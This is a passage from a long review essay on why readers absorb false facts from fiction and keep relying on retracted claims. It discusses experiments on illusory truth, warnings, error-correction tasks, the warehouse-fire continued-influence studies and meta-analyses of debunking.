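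Anna Ichino and Gregory Currie suggested in 2017 that trust in authors makes the problem worse. Readers come to see an author they admire as a friend, and may then accept the author's values and factual claims without evidence that the author is reliable. Unlike the memory-error account, theirs implies that liking an author increases leakage even when readers remember the source. An experimenter could test this by giving readers the same false claims in stories by authors they like and dislike.

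The arguments about usefulness and justification can both be right, because a habit of learning from fiction can be useful on average even if a reader could not defend each belief it produces. But readers of a story written for an experiment have less excuse for believing what they read than readers of Hilary Mantel, because they know nothing about the author's reliability.

### Currie's doubts about the larger benefits

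Some defenders of fiction claim that it also teaches empathy, moral judgment and what unfamiliar experiences are like. If so, those benefits would outweigh a few false facts. In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), Currie accepted that readers can learn facts from reliable authors but found little evidence for these larger claims. According to Lamarque's review of the book, also titled *Imagining and Knowing*, one of Currie's reasons is that novelists show readers characters' thoughts directly, which could make readers too confident about understanding real people, whose thoughts they have to guess.

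Currie also proposed that readers may only be *pretending* to learn about the world, as part of the same game in which they pretend the characters exist. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, in another review, *Imagining and Knowing*, objects that people can learn something real while pretending. The story experiments support this objection for facts, since readers later use what they learned from the stories in a general knowledge test. The experiments don't show whether a reader who feels wiser about love has learned anything.

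In *Learning from Fiction?*, Boyd replies that Currie sets too strict a standard, because science also advances through bold ideas that later turn out to be wrong. This comparison is only partly convincing, because scientists have methods for finding and discarding their mistakes, while someone who learned the wrong capital for a country from a novel may never have a reason to look it up.

Currie and colleagues later meta-analysed 130 studies with more than 30,000 participants. Currie (2024) reports in *Art and civic values* that reading short pieces of fiction produced small mental benefits, and that people who had read more fiction over their lives did slightly better on tests. The benefits were larger than those of reading nonfiction. However, the lifetime results are correlations, so people with better social skills may just enjoy novels more. The experimental benefits may also be brief.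 Very few of the studies tested for harm, so the meta-analysis can't show whether the benefits outweigh the errors.

### Fiction as practice, simulation or entertainment

Some researchers have looked for evolutionary reasons why people spend so much time on stories they know to be false. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that fiction lets people practise mental abilities they need in real life, much as play-fighting prepares young animals for real fights. Raymond Mar and Keith Oatley described fiction as a simulation of social life that can improve empathy and help readers understand people unlike themselves.

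Both proposals predict that fiction improves skills, which a memory-error account does not. The small benefits in the 130 studies are consistent with this prediction, but Currie and colleagues report that researchers have struggled to replicate some of the apparent improvements in empathy. Even a large improvement would not show why readers repeat false facts, because practice doesn't require leakage. A pilot can become more skilled in a flight simulator without believing that the simulated storm was real.

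These proposals would be relevant to leakage if they predicted which claims leak. If fiction is mainly a way to learn about other people, readers should absorb false claims about how people behave more readily than equally plausible ones about oceans. The studies of empathy did not test this, so the idea remains a plausible but untested explanation of leakage.

*Why and How Did Narrative Fictions Evolve* (Dubourg and Baumard, 2022) argues that fiction is a by-product of abilities and interests, such as curiosity about other people, that evolved for other purposes. It treats stories as an entertainment technology that makes use of these interests. *Exploratory preferences explain the human fascination for imaginary worlds in fictional stories* (Dubourg, Thouzeau and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to settings such as Hogwarts, and proposes that imaginary worlds appeal to a taste for exploration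 that evolved to help people find useful information in real places. It therefore predicts that people who like exploring, including those high in the personality trait of openness to experience, will also like imaginary worlds.

The memory-error account does not make this prediction. But the prediction is about what people enjoy, so confirming it would not show that they believe more of what they read. A test of leakage would have to measure whether curious readers absorb more false details about a setting than other readers who remember the story equally well.

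In a separate chapter, Dubourg and Baumard conclude that fiction has no direct causal effect on beliefs. *These are just stories, Mulder* supports this conclusion for belief in conspiracies. The researchers showed 37 people an episode of *The X-Files*, a television series about government conspiracies and aliens, and found that they were no more inclined to believe in conspiracies than a control group of 41. But a study this small could detect only a fairly large effect, and one episode may do little to change a viewer's general outlook.

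Dubourg and Baumard's conclusion is too sweeping for the kind of facts in the story experiments, where false claims changed readers' confidence as well as their answers. It may be more accurate for broad attitudes, which people hold for more reasons than a single story can supply.

### Imagination built from the machinery of belief

In *Imagination and delusion*, the philosopher Neil Levy offers a different reason why quarantine might leak. He suggests that imagination evolved by reusing the mechanisms of memory, and notes that forming a mental image activates some of the same brain areas as seeing. Because these mechanisms originally produced beliefs, they may sometimes lead people to believe that an imagined event happened.

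Levy also argues that imagination has to resemble belief to be useful. People imagine carrying out a plan to find out what would really happen, so they fill in the scene with real-world facts. If imagination were completely sealed off from belief, it would be useless for planning, because nothing a person worked out in it could affect what they did.

But planning requires us to carry only some conclusions from imagination into belief. Someone who imagines driving over a mountain pass in snow should come to believe that the road would be dangerous *if* it snowed, not that it is snowing. So the argument shows that imagination must inform belief, but not that it must produce false beliefs.

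Levy's main example of imagined events becoming beliefs is Paul Ingram, who at first denied his daughters' accusations of abuse. At his pastor's urging, Ingram tried to recover memories of the events by imagining them. He eventually confessed, even to bizarre crimes involving Satanic ceremonies, and received a 20-year sentence. Imagining may have contributed to his confession, but the accusations and the pressure to remember may have too, so we can't tell from this case how much effect imagining had.

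Levy's proposal differs from the memory-error account in one testable way. If people believe an imagined event only because they have forgotten imagining it, those who remember imagining it should not become more confident that it happened. If imagination can produce belief directly, as Levy proposes, some of them should become more confident. Levy draws on other researchers' findings and does not report such a test. The imagination-inflation experiments could test this by asking participants whether they remember imagining each event before they rate how likely it is to have happened.

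## What makes readers absorb more or less from fiction

A reader who already knows a subject, or who reads slowly after a warning about errors, ought to pick up fewer false facts from a story. The explanations of leakage lead to different predictions about what should reduce it. If rejecting a false claim takes effort, extra time and simpler prose should help. If people repeat false facts because they forget where they read them, those with the best memory for sources should repeat the fewest. If trusting stories is a useful habit, readers should trust far-fetched stories less and keep believing facts they already know.

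### Knowing the right answer beforehand

Fazio and colleagues found in *Creating illusions of knowledge* that stories misled people as much about facts they already knew as about facts they didn't. To find out what people knew, they quizzed them two weeks before the stories, which contained errors such as naming Franklin instead of Edison as the inventor of the light bulb.

This result fits poorly with both the view that readers routinely check what they read and the useful-learning explanation. It fits better with the view that readers accept claims before checking them, provided that readers of fiction seldom go on to check. The lost-source explanation accounts for why readers think of "Franklin" without remembering that it came from the story, but not for why they choose it over an answer they knew well.

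Perhaps the readers knew the answers but did not have them in mind. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* describes experiments that tested this. In the first, people studied questions with their correct answers either a few minutes or a week before reading misleading stories. In two others, they had to recall the answers, again either a few minutes or a week beforehand. Studying the answers just before the stories protected people from repeating the errors, but recalling the answers did not.

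Recently studying the facts protected people, which suggests that knowledge helps when it is fresh. Recalling an answer should refresh it too, so something else must have cancelled the benefit. The researchers suggest that recalling a fact may help people absorb misinformation about it. *Telling a good story*, a paper on eyewitness memory, makes a similar argument. Answering questions about an event makes people more suggestible when false details come in a later narrative, but less so when the false details come inside questions. One proposed reason is that a question draws attention to its subject, so people learn details about that subject better when it comes up again.

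In the two-week experiment, recalling "Edison" on the first quiz may therefore have made readers more likely to take in "Franklin", reducing the protection their knowledge would have given. Two weeks is a long time for such an effect to last, but testing knowledge only after the reading would avoid the problem.

### Whether an easy sentence can override knowledge

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues tested whether knowledge prevents the illusory truth effect. They judged what people knew from published norms and from a test at the end of the experiment. Repetition made statements seem truer even when people knew better. The researchers call this "knowledge neglect", meaning people fail to use what they know when a statement is easy to process.

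The researchers also compared two models of how people judge whether a sentence is true. In the knowledge-first model, a person searches memory and answers correctly if the search succeeds. If it fails, the person relies on how easy the sentence feels, or guesses. In the ease-first model, a person answers "true" at once if the sentence feels easy, and searches memory only if it doesn't.

*K* is the chance of finding the relevant knowledge, *F* is the chance that the sentence feels easy enough to seem true, and *G* is the chance of guessing "true". The chance of wrongly answering "true" to a false statement is (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*] if readers rely on knowledge first, and *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G* if they rely on ease first. In the invented example below, *G* is 50 percent and repetition raises *F* from 10 to 20 percent.

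| Wrong "true" answers, before and after repetition | Obscure falsehood (*K* = 20%) | Well-known falsehood (*K* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | 44%, 48% | 5.5%, 6% |
| Ease first | 46%, 52% | 14.5%, 24% |

The models differ little for the obscure falsehood. For the well-known one, repetition adds half a point if knowledge comes first and 9.5 points if ease comes first. An experiment can therefore distinguish the models only if it uses falsehoods that nearly everyone recognises.

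In the 2015 study, the ease-first model fitted the data better. Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer disputed this in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025). They pointed out that the study had counted a false statement as "known" if 60 percent of people in a preliminary sample judged it correctly, which leaves many people who didn't know it was false. The final knowledge test had also shown the true and false versions together, and picking the true statement from a pair is easier than spotting that a single statement is false. They then revised both models, mainly by allowing for knowledge to be harder to retrieve for false statements than for true ones. The revised models fitted seven existing data sets about equally well.

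To distinguish between the knowledge-first and ease-first models, Shechter and Klauer wrote falsehoods that were plainly absurd. In their first experiment, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were, and later judged those 60 and 60 new ones as true or false. Repetition raised "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for absurd ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the ease-first model fitted them badly.

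In their second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg received a hint before each statement. For example, a helpful hint before "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful hints made people much more accurate but did not change the size of the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model again did better than the competing model, although this time its predictions also differed significantly from the data.

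The claim that ease takes priority over knowledge has therefore lost most of its support. The original observation has held up better, because repetition made even absurd statements seem slightly more true. Knowledge seems to weaken the effect without removing it. This doesn't explain why, in the story experiments, knowing the facts beforehand did not weaken the effect at all. Perhaps readers of a story, unlike people judging a statement, have no reason to recall what they know.

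### Warnings, simpler prose and extra time

*Learning errors from fiction* found that students repeated just as many errors from simple stories as from harder ones, even though the simple stories left them more attention for finding mistakes. Marsh and Fazio ran this test after a general warning had failed to reduce errors. If readers fail to check because checking is hard work, easier reading should help. They warned all the students and gave them stories written for either sixth-grade or twelfth-grade readers.

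When researchers slowed the stories down, readers gave more of the false answers on the later test. By contrast, slower presentation reduces many other kinds of false memory, because people use the extra time to notice that something is wrong.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers accept false claims because they lack the mental resources to reject them. Readers more likely used the extra time to learn the sentence, including its error. In the original experiments by Marsh, Meade and Roediger, people also absorbed more errors when they read the stories more than once, which fits this explanation.

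Readers who accept a claim in fiction before checking it can go on believing it if they are able to check but not inclined to. A general warning might then fail because people forget it once the plot gets going. Incentives do not obviously solve the problem. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* describes an experiment in which a cue meant to motivate people did not change the effect of repetition on belief, even when they could draw on relevant knowledge.

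Warnings work much better for eyewitnesses. In a typical experiment, people see an event, read an account of it that contains false details, and then answer questions about what they saw. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* reviews many studies in which warnings reduced the influence of the false details, including some warnings given only after people had read the account. An eyewitness who learns that the account was unreliable can rely on a memory of the event instead. Readers who doubt that the Atlantic is the largest ocean can use only their general knowledge, and few people can remember learning about the size of oceans.

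The contrast is a problem for the lost-source explanation. Soon after reading, people can usually tell where an answer came from, and a warning just before the quiz should prompt them to check. Yet Rapp and colleagues note that warnings about stories fail whether they come before or after reading. Forgetting the source may still matter weeks later, but it probably explains little of why readers repeat a story's false facts within an hour of reading it.

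### Checking one sentence at a time

Readers repeat fewer of a story's errors when they have to look for errors continuously. In the last experiment in *Learning errors from fiction*, students pressed a key whenever they detected a mistake, and they later repeated fewer of the stories' errors. Dreyer (2013), in *Research Bulletin*, reports that they still repeated about 5 percent of the errors they had noticed. The people who read slowed-down stories also repeated fewer errors if they had to mark whether each sentence contained one.

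Rapp and colleagues asked 28 students to correct anything they believed was inaccurate in the college story as they read it. The students corrected about half of the eight false claims. They later misjudged 18.5 percent of statements on topics where they had read a false claim, compared with 29.4 percent for students who had only read the story. Readers of the unrelated detective story had misjudged 14.5 percent. Measured against that baseline, correcting the story cut the leakage rate from 14.9 percentage points to 4.0, a reduction of 73 percent.

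These figures come from separate experiments, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 96 students randomly assigned to three tasks. They also removed the passages in which characters argued for their claims, because a vivid story about someone trapped by a seat belt might understandably persuade a reader.

| Task | Wrong judgments after true claims | Wrong judgments after false claims |
|---|---|---|
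| Reading only | 9.4% | 19.5% |
| Correcting errors | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Highlighting errors | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Students who only read the story still made twice as many mistakes after false claims, so assertions can mislead without any supporting argument. Correcting or highlighting errors removed the difference. Correcting the story took students about four and a half minutes longer than only reading it, but the benefit remained after the researchers allowed for reading time.

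Students benefited mainly on topics where they caught the false claim. Those asked to correct errors later misjudged 4 percent of the topics where they had marked a false claim and 27 percent of those where they had missed one. For students given highlighters, the figures were 2 and 23 percent. Rapp and colleagues conclude that a critical frame of mind is not enough and that readers have to spot the particular error. This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of marking. Students are more likely to mark a false claim if they know the subject well, and they would probably have judged that topic correctly anyway. Comparing students randomly assigned to different tasks gives better evidence that checking helps.

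It also matters who does the checking. Rapp and colleagues cite research in which the experimenters marked possible errors for the reader, for instance by changing the colour of the text. This did not reduce readers' reliance on the errors and sometimes increased it. Coloured text alerts readers to a possible error without making them recall what is right, and it draws their attention to the false claim. The specific warnings about history films worked, perhaps because they made clear exactly what the error was.

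Studies of repeated statements suggest the same. Warren (2019), in *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true*, describes research suggesting that people can resist the illusory truth effect by behaving like fact-checkers and using their own knowledge. Similarly, in the pooled results of Ye and colleagues, repetition had much less effect on people who had judged the statements' truth the first time.

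Together, these results support a version of acceptance before checking in which readers can reject false claims about familiar subjects but usually don't try. They count against the stronger claim that readers check automatically whenever they have the relevant knowledge. Effort also can't make up for missing knowledge, since a reader who has never heard of Helsinki cannot correct a story that makes Oslo the capital of Finland.

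### How much a label removes

Most readers get no warning about errors, only a label such as the word "novel" on a cover. The label effect is the share of leakage that disappears when people know that the material is fictional or false. If *R* is the leakage rate without the label and *L* is the rate with it, the label effect is (*R* − *L*) / *R*. For example, a label that cuts leakage from 20 points to 15 has an effect of 25 percent.

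A researcher needs four groups of readers to test whether labeling a story as true or as fiction changes how much they absorb from it. Two groups read the misleading story, one told it is true and the other told it is fiction, and two read the neutral version with the same labels. Without a neutral group for each label, the researcher could not tell whether the label had changed what people learned or only how they guessed.

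Even then, the measurement is imprecise. Suppose each group has 100 readers, who answer one question each. Ten percent give the false answer after either neutral version, 30 percent after the misleading story with a "true" label, and 25 percent after the same story with a "fiction" label. The label effect is again 25 percent, but it is calculated from a difference of 5 points with a standard error of nearly 8. The experimenter would need far more readers or many more questions per reader.

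In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017), around 1,800 online participants, with an average age of 51, read the same short story by the Dutch writer Martin Rombouts. Half were told that Rombouts was a columnist whose work always drew on a real event, and half that he wrote fictional stories inspired by his imagination. What they were told made no difference to how long they took to read the story, how absorbed they felt or how well they recognised pictures of its events.

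Earlier experiments had found differences, but they told people that a text came from a newspaper or a novel. In one, by Rolf Zwaan, people who thought they were reading a newspaper read faster and remembered the situations better, while those who thought they were reading literature remembered more of the exact wording. Hartung and colleagues suggest that people read newspapers and novels for different purposes, and that these purposes change how they read more than their beliefs about whether the events happened do.

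The Dutch experiment could not test whether a label protects readers from false facts, because its stories did not contain any for readers to repeat. It does make it less likely that the "fiction" label protects people by making them read more warily. We might expect wary readers to slow down or feel less absorbed, and the participants did neither. The label could still help later, when a person remembers a claim and wonders whether to believe it. The label was also mild, since a column "inspired by" a real event need not be accurate in every detail.

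Other results allow rough estimates of the label effect for particular kinds of marking. It is close to zero for general warnings about errors in stories and films, and may be close to 100 percent for the specific warnings about films. For repeated statements, Ye and colleagues calculated average effects of 0.47 standard deviations after mere reading or hearing and −0.18 when something had marked the statements as false. The difference between these averages is 0.65, which gives a label effect of 0.65 / 0.47, or 138 percent. A figure above 100 percent means that people trusted the marked statements less than new ones. The averages come from different studies, so the exact percentage means little, but marking a claim has a much larger effect than marking a whole text.

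A story's setting may do more than its cover to keep readers from absorbing false claims. Rapp and colleagues report that people relied less on false claims from stories with fantastic settings, such as science fiction and fantasy, than on similar claims from stories set in ordinary places. The useful-learning explanation predicts this, because a novel about dragons is a poorer guide to the world than a novel about a college. The theory that people accept claims before checking them predicts it only if strange settings also make readers more critical. But readers may also remember less of the claims because they are busy working out how a strange world operates. Experimenters would have to test memory for the claims before attributing the effect to readers' judgment.

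### Absorption in a story

Many writers on fiction think stories mislead people because they are engrossing. Psychologists call this absorption, or transportation, and measure it with questionnaires. Hartung and colleagues used one with 18 items on how closely readers concentrated, whether they pictured the events, what they felt for the main character and how far they seemed to enter the story's world.

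Rapp and colleagues cite several papers, including one by Green and Brock from 2000, that link this kind of engagement to greater acceptance of what a text says and to changes in belief. Absorbed readers may lose touch with what they know and so miss errors, as Richter and colleagues proposed to explain why automatic checking fails in stories. But people may also become more absorbed in stories whose message they already find agreeable.

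In *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, Fazio, Dolan and Marsh tested whether absorption in a story makes readers learn more false facts from it. They put the same kind of misleading references into coherent stories and into lists of sentences, which they matched on several other features. Readers found the stories more engaging, but the lists misled them more in both experiments. This suggests that absorption isn't the main reason people learn false facts from fiction.

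The researchers propose that a story encourages people to connect events into a whole, so they pay less attention to minor details, such as which ocean a ship is crossing. In a list, each sentence stands alone and gets more attention. To test this, they had some people fill in missing letters as they read, which made them attend to individual words. The task increased leakage from stories but made no difference for lists, where people were presumably already attending to each sentence.

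The better explanation for the effect of filling in letters is that people repeat a false fact only if they have learned it, and anything that helps them learn the sentence without judging it will increase leakage. This would also explain the effect of slower presentation. Someone who thinks readers accept statements before checking them could argue instead that filling in letters takes effort, which left readers too busy to reject the errors, but then it should have increased leakage from lists as well.

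Other evidence against a large role for absorption is weaker. Rapp and colleagues measured transportation in readers of the college story and found no correlation with their mistakes. With only 28 readers, however, only a correlation above about 0.37 would have been statistically significant. *Story stimuli for instantiating true and false beliefs about the world* (Salovich, Imundo and Rapp, 2022) presents 39 conversations of 125 to 150 words each, in which a character makes a true or false claim about a subject such as exercise or flu vaccination. The false claims increased people's later mistakes, although readers have little time to become absorbed in a text that takes under a minute to read.

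Transportation may still matter to persuasion. A story about a bereaved family might change a reader's attitude to drunk driving by making them feel the loss, which a list of sentences could hardly do. The comparison with lists concerns incidental facts, not the point of a story. Absorption may even protect readers slightly from false incidental facts, because absorbed readers are less likely to remember them.

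### Age, memory and ability

Comparing groups of people is another way to test whether forgetting the source causes leakage. Older adults often have more trouble remembering where they learned something, and people with Alzheimer's disease have much more. If forgetting the source is the cause, both groups might be expected to repeat more false facts than young adults.

A 2005 study by Marsh and colleagues found that false facts in stories misled healthy older adults less than younger ones, and that stories influenced people with very mild or mild Alzheimer's dementia even less. Stories influenced people with dementia most when the situation reminded them that the stories might contain the answers.

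The researchers concluded that readers use partly different kinds of memory for true and false facts. A true fact in a story revives something the person already knows, such as the link between Moscow and Russia, and people in the early stages of dementia can still benefit from this. A person has to remember reading a false fact to repeat it, and dementia damages memory for recent experiences early on.

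This is compatible with the lost-source explanation, which requires people to remember the claim but forget its origin. Someone who forgets both will not repeat the error. The healthy older adults may also have resisted the false claims because they had known the correct facts for longer. But the study shows that a generally poor memory is no reason to expect someone to absorb more errors from fiction.

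Fazio and Marsh found that the older children in their study repeated errors from the stories they heard, while the younger children did not. The older children were also better at remembering which facts had come from the stories, so errors about the source could not explain why they were more suggestible. They had probably just learned more of what they heard.

General ability seems to offer little protection. Warren mentions earlier research in which cognitive ability, the preference for definite answers and the tendency to think intuitively or analytically did not change how prone people were to the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe repeated claims. Leakage is not limited to students either. Salovich and colleagues found the same pattern in participants recruited online, including lower confidence in correct judgments after people had read false claims.

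### The evidence for each factor

The figures below use different measures, so their sizes cannot be compared across rows. "Strong" means several experiments agree, and "weak" means the result comes from a single comparison or has an obvious alternative explanation.

| Factor | Direction | Size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having known the fact two weeks earlier | No protection from stories | Equal leakage for known and unknown facts | Moderate; the earlier quiz may have contributed |
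| Absurdity of a repeated claim | Less effect of repetition | 0.17 standard deviations, against 0.25 for plausible falsehoods | Moderate; not tested with stories |
| Studying the answer minutes before | Less leakage | Protection from study, none from recall | Moderate |
| General warning | No reliable change | Label effect near zero | Strong for stories and films |
| Simpler prose | No change | No reduction in errors | Weak; one experiment |
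| Slower presentation | More leakage | An increase in false answers | Moderate |
| Correcting or marking errors | Less leakage | About 73% less in one comparison; no remaining difference between true and false claims in another | Strong for familiar facts |
| "True" or "fictional" label | No change in reading | No difference among about 1,800 readers | Strong for reading, none for belief |
| Fantastic setting | Less leakage | A reduction compared with ordinary settings | Weak; memory may explain it |
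| Story instead of a matched list | Less leakage | Lower in both experiments, despite greater engagement | Moderate |
| Healthy old age | Less leakage | Smaller than in younger adults | Weak; older adults may know more |
| Early Alzheimer's dementia | Less leakage | Reduced effects of stories | Moderate |

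## Why retracted claims keep influencing people

People often keep using a claim in their reasoning after its source has withdrawn it, which psychologists call the continued-influence effect. This happens even though a newspaper correction denies a specific claim, which should protect readers better than the word "novel" on a cover. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of the supposed link between childhood vaccination and autism, which many parents still believed after health authorities pointed out that there was no good evidence for it.

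### The warehouse fire

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised the standard test in 1988, with a series of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. In *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), Johnson and Seifert gave 64 students a version with 13 messages. One message blames a short circuit in a closet. In the next, a police investigator reports that the closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Other messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas would explain. The investigator later reports that the closet was actually empty.

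Some students read this correction immediately after the claim, and others read it near the end of the series. A control group read only that the closet was empty. After ten minutes on another task, the students answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" A coder counted the answers consistent with paint or gas having been stored carelessly in the warehouse.

| Group | Answers implying careless storage | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
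|---|---|---|
| Never told about paint or gas | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Corrected immediately | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Corrected later | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Forgetting the correction cannot explain these results. All the students who read the correction late remembered it, as did 91 percent of those who read it immediately, and excluding the few who forgot did not change the pattern.

This experiment had no group that read the claim without a correction, so it can't show how much the correction helped. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) added such a group. Students who never saw a correction averaged 3.88 answers implying careless storage, and those who saw one averaged 3.40, a difference that was not significant. A third group read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered this when asked, but they averaged only 1.13 such answers. Evidently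 the paint had to be somewhere it could have fed the fire, and just having it in mind was not enough.

However, these answers are weak evidence of belief. One question asked for the "possible" cause of the fumes, which invites speculation, so a student might have offered paint because it was the only suggestion available. When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13 percent of all the students blamed the paint and gas. That figure is also hard to interpret, because someone who blamed the faulty wiring might still have thought that paint made the fire worse.

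### Supplying another cause

In a second experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave some of their 81 students a different explanation for the fire. After the correction, these students read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums.

| Group | Answers implying careless storage | Answers implying arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
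| Paint, then correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint, then correction and arson evidence | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Arson evidence only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

We can use the label-effect calculation to find the share of the claim's influence that a correction removes, with the arson-only group as the baseline. The plain correction removed 0.18 of the 2.22 answers that the claim had added, or 8 percent. A correction that also gave another cause removed 77 percent.

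The alternative cause did much less to stop students from mentioning the paint, removing only 7 percent of the influence by that measure. But the count included mentions in a free summary of the reports, where a student might describe the paint as part of the story and leave out the correction. The answers about the fire are a better measure of what students used in their reasoning.

### How much a correction removes on average

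*Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) later pooled many such experiments, covering 52 samples and 6,878 participants. Misinformation shifted people's beliefs and attitudes by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, which is very large. Corrections shifted them back by 1.14 to 1.33, and an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 remained. Using the middle of each range, corrections removed about 45 percent of the original effect and left about a third. These shares don't add up to 100 percent, so neither is exact. Misinformation persisted more when people had thought of their own reasons to believe it.

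Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, found a much smaller remaining effect across 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The correlation was barely significant at −.05, equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations in an experiment with two equal groups. The two estimates differ too much to treat as measurements of the same quantity.

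A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Dolores Albarracín, after a revision, put the average effect of debunking science misinformation at 0.11 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this average counts the belief a correction removes as positive and the belief that survives as negative, so the two largely cancel out.

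*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) separates how much corrections reduce belief from how much belief remains. Corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 remained. Simmons compares averaging the two effects to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five they still wanted to lose, and concluding that the diet had no effect.

In their reply to Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) said they had never claimed that corrections had no effect. They defined a score of zero to mean that as much misinformation survived as the correction removed. They also pointed out that only 28 percent of the experiments had measured both effects, so pooling let them use more of the evidence. They estimated the correction effect alone at 0.39.

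The critics are right that a correction that removes as much influence as it leaves has removed half of it, which is a useful amount. Based on Simmons's figures, the share is 0.48 / 0.87, or 55 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the two numbers come from different experiments, and Simmons warns against citing such averages at all when the studies differ so much.

The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), likewise concludes that debunking reduces misperceptions without eliminating them. Debunking works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong, much as the arson evidence helped Johnson and Seifert's students.

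The effect is less clear for impressions of people. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) combined three experiments on retracted claims about a person. It found no significant continued influence on how likeable participants thought the person was or on the inferences they drew, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect.

### Why a claim survives its retraction

The arson experiment suggests that people fail to update their mental model, their picture of how an event's causes and effects fit together. If they remove the paint from the model, the explosions and fumes have no cause, so without another explanation they may keep using the false claim. This also explains why students ignored the paint in the shop across the street, since it wasn't the cause of anything in their model.

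Another possibility is that people remember the correction but don't retrieve it at the right moment. A question about toxic fumes may remind them of the paint but not of the correction. The students' good memory for the correction doesn't rule this out, because they were asked about it only after the other questions. Swire-Thompson (2022) cites a 2020 study by Wahlheim, Alexander and Peske in which people believed misinformation less when they remembered its correction. Reminding people of the misinformation and its correction also made their beliefs more accurate. This is better evidence, because people who remember corrections may differ from others in other ways.

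Johnson and Seifert's 1992 experiment tested a narrower memory explanation, that readers might use the paint to explain the fumes before they reach the correction, and then fail to find and revise every conclusion they have drawn. Some students read the correction immediately after the claim, which left them almost no time to draw such conclusions, and read about the explosions and fumes only afterwards. They still relied on the paint as much as students who read the correction later, so they must have used the claim after learning that it was false.

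People may also have good reason to distrust a retraction. In *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) argue that retracted claims can keep influencing people who reason soundly about sources. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the closet held paint. A witness then reports seeing paint, and such a report is four times as likely if the paint was there as if it wasn't. The reader's odds rise from 1 to 4 to even, or 50 percent.

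If an equally reliable witness then denies the claim, the odds return to 1 to 4 and the claim has no lasting influence. But if the denial comes from the warehouse's owner, who would probably deny careless storage whether or not it was true, it might be only 1.5 times as likely if the closet was empty as if it was not. The odds then fall from even to 2 to 3, or 40 percent, so a reader who reasons correctly still keeps two thirds of the claim's influence.

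Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, found that ordinary people intuitively make the assumptions about sources that this argument depends on. In the 2020 study, however, Desai and colleagues found that many individuals accepted the assumptions but very few could carry out the full calculation. People may therefore be right to give a retraction limited weight but still give it too much or too little.

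The arson experiment can't show whether the retracted claim keeps its influence because readers distrust the retraction or because the retraction leaves the fire unexplained. Petrol-soaked rags give readers another cause, but they also make it easier to believe the closet was empty, because paint is no longer needed to explain the fire. A better test would vary who makes the retraction and supply no other cause. A retraction from a highly trustworthy source should then remove most of the claim's influence if distrust is responsible, but leave much of it if the missing explanation is.

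Walter and Tukachinsky's pooled results give some support to distrust as an explanation, since corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. But in the warehouse reports, the same police investigator made the claim and withdrew it, and the withdrawal had almost no effect. Readers might trust an investigator less for changing his story, but that would be a reason to discount both messages, not only the second. Distrust alone is therefore unlikely to explain the warehouse results. A gap in the mental model explains them best, although failing to think of the correction may also contribute.

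### Whether corrections backfire

Some researchers feared that corrections could do more harm than good. A 2010 study by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made this idea famous. In it, a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq appeared to strengthen the false belief among some conservatives. Familiarity was another reason for concern, because a correction usually has to repeat the false claim, and repeated claims tend to seem truer.

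If corrections can backfire by making a false claim familiar, the risk should be greatest for people who first meet the claim in its correction. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested this by giving some people a correction without the misinformation. In the second experiment, 604 participants answered immediately or after a delay, and the corrections did not backfire in either case.

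The experiment suggests that corrections fade. The correction accounted for 49 percent of the relevant variation in people's reliance on the misinformation when they answered immediately, but only 7 percent after the delay. The effect of the misinformation also fell, from 43 to 15 percent, so people were forgetting the claim as well as its correction.

Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) found in four experiments, reported in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, that a correction's format made little difference. If repeating a falsehood while correcting it were as risky as some feared, we might expect format to matter more. The pooled estimates also show that corrections reduce belief in the falsehood on average. Corrections may still backfire with particular people on particular topics, but they usually don't, and fear of backfire is a poor reason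 to leave a falsehood uncorrected.

### Statements labelled false from the start

People may already have accepted a claim by the time it is retracted. If they learn that it is false when they first see it, they may never accept it. Koger's (2026) master's thesis, *Clarifying the Illusory Truth Effect*, tested this with 102 people who saw trivia statements three times each. Half of the statements carried the label "true" or "false", and the rest had no label. A week later, the participants judged these statements and an equal number of new ones.

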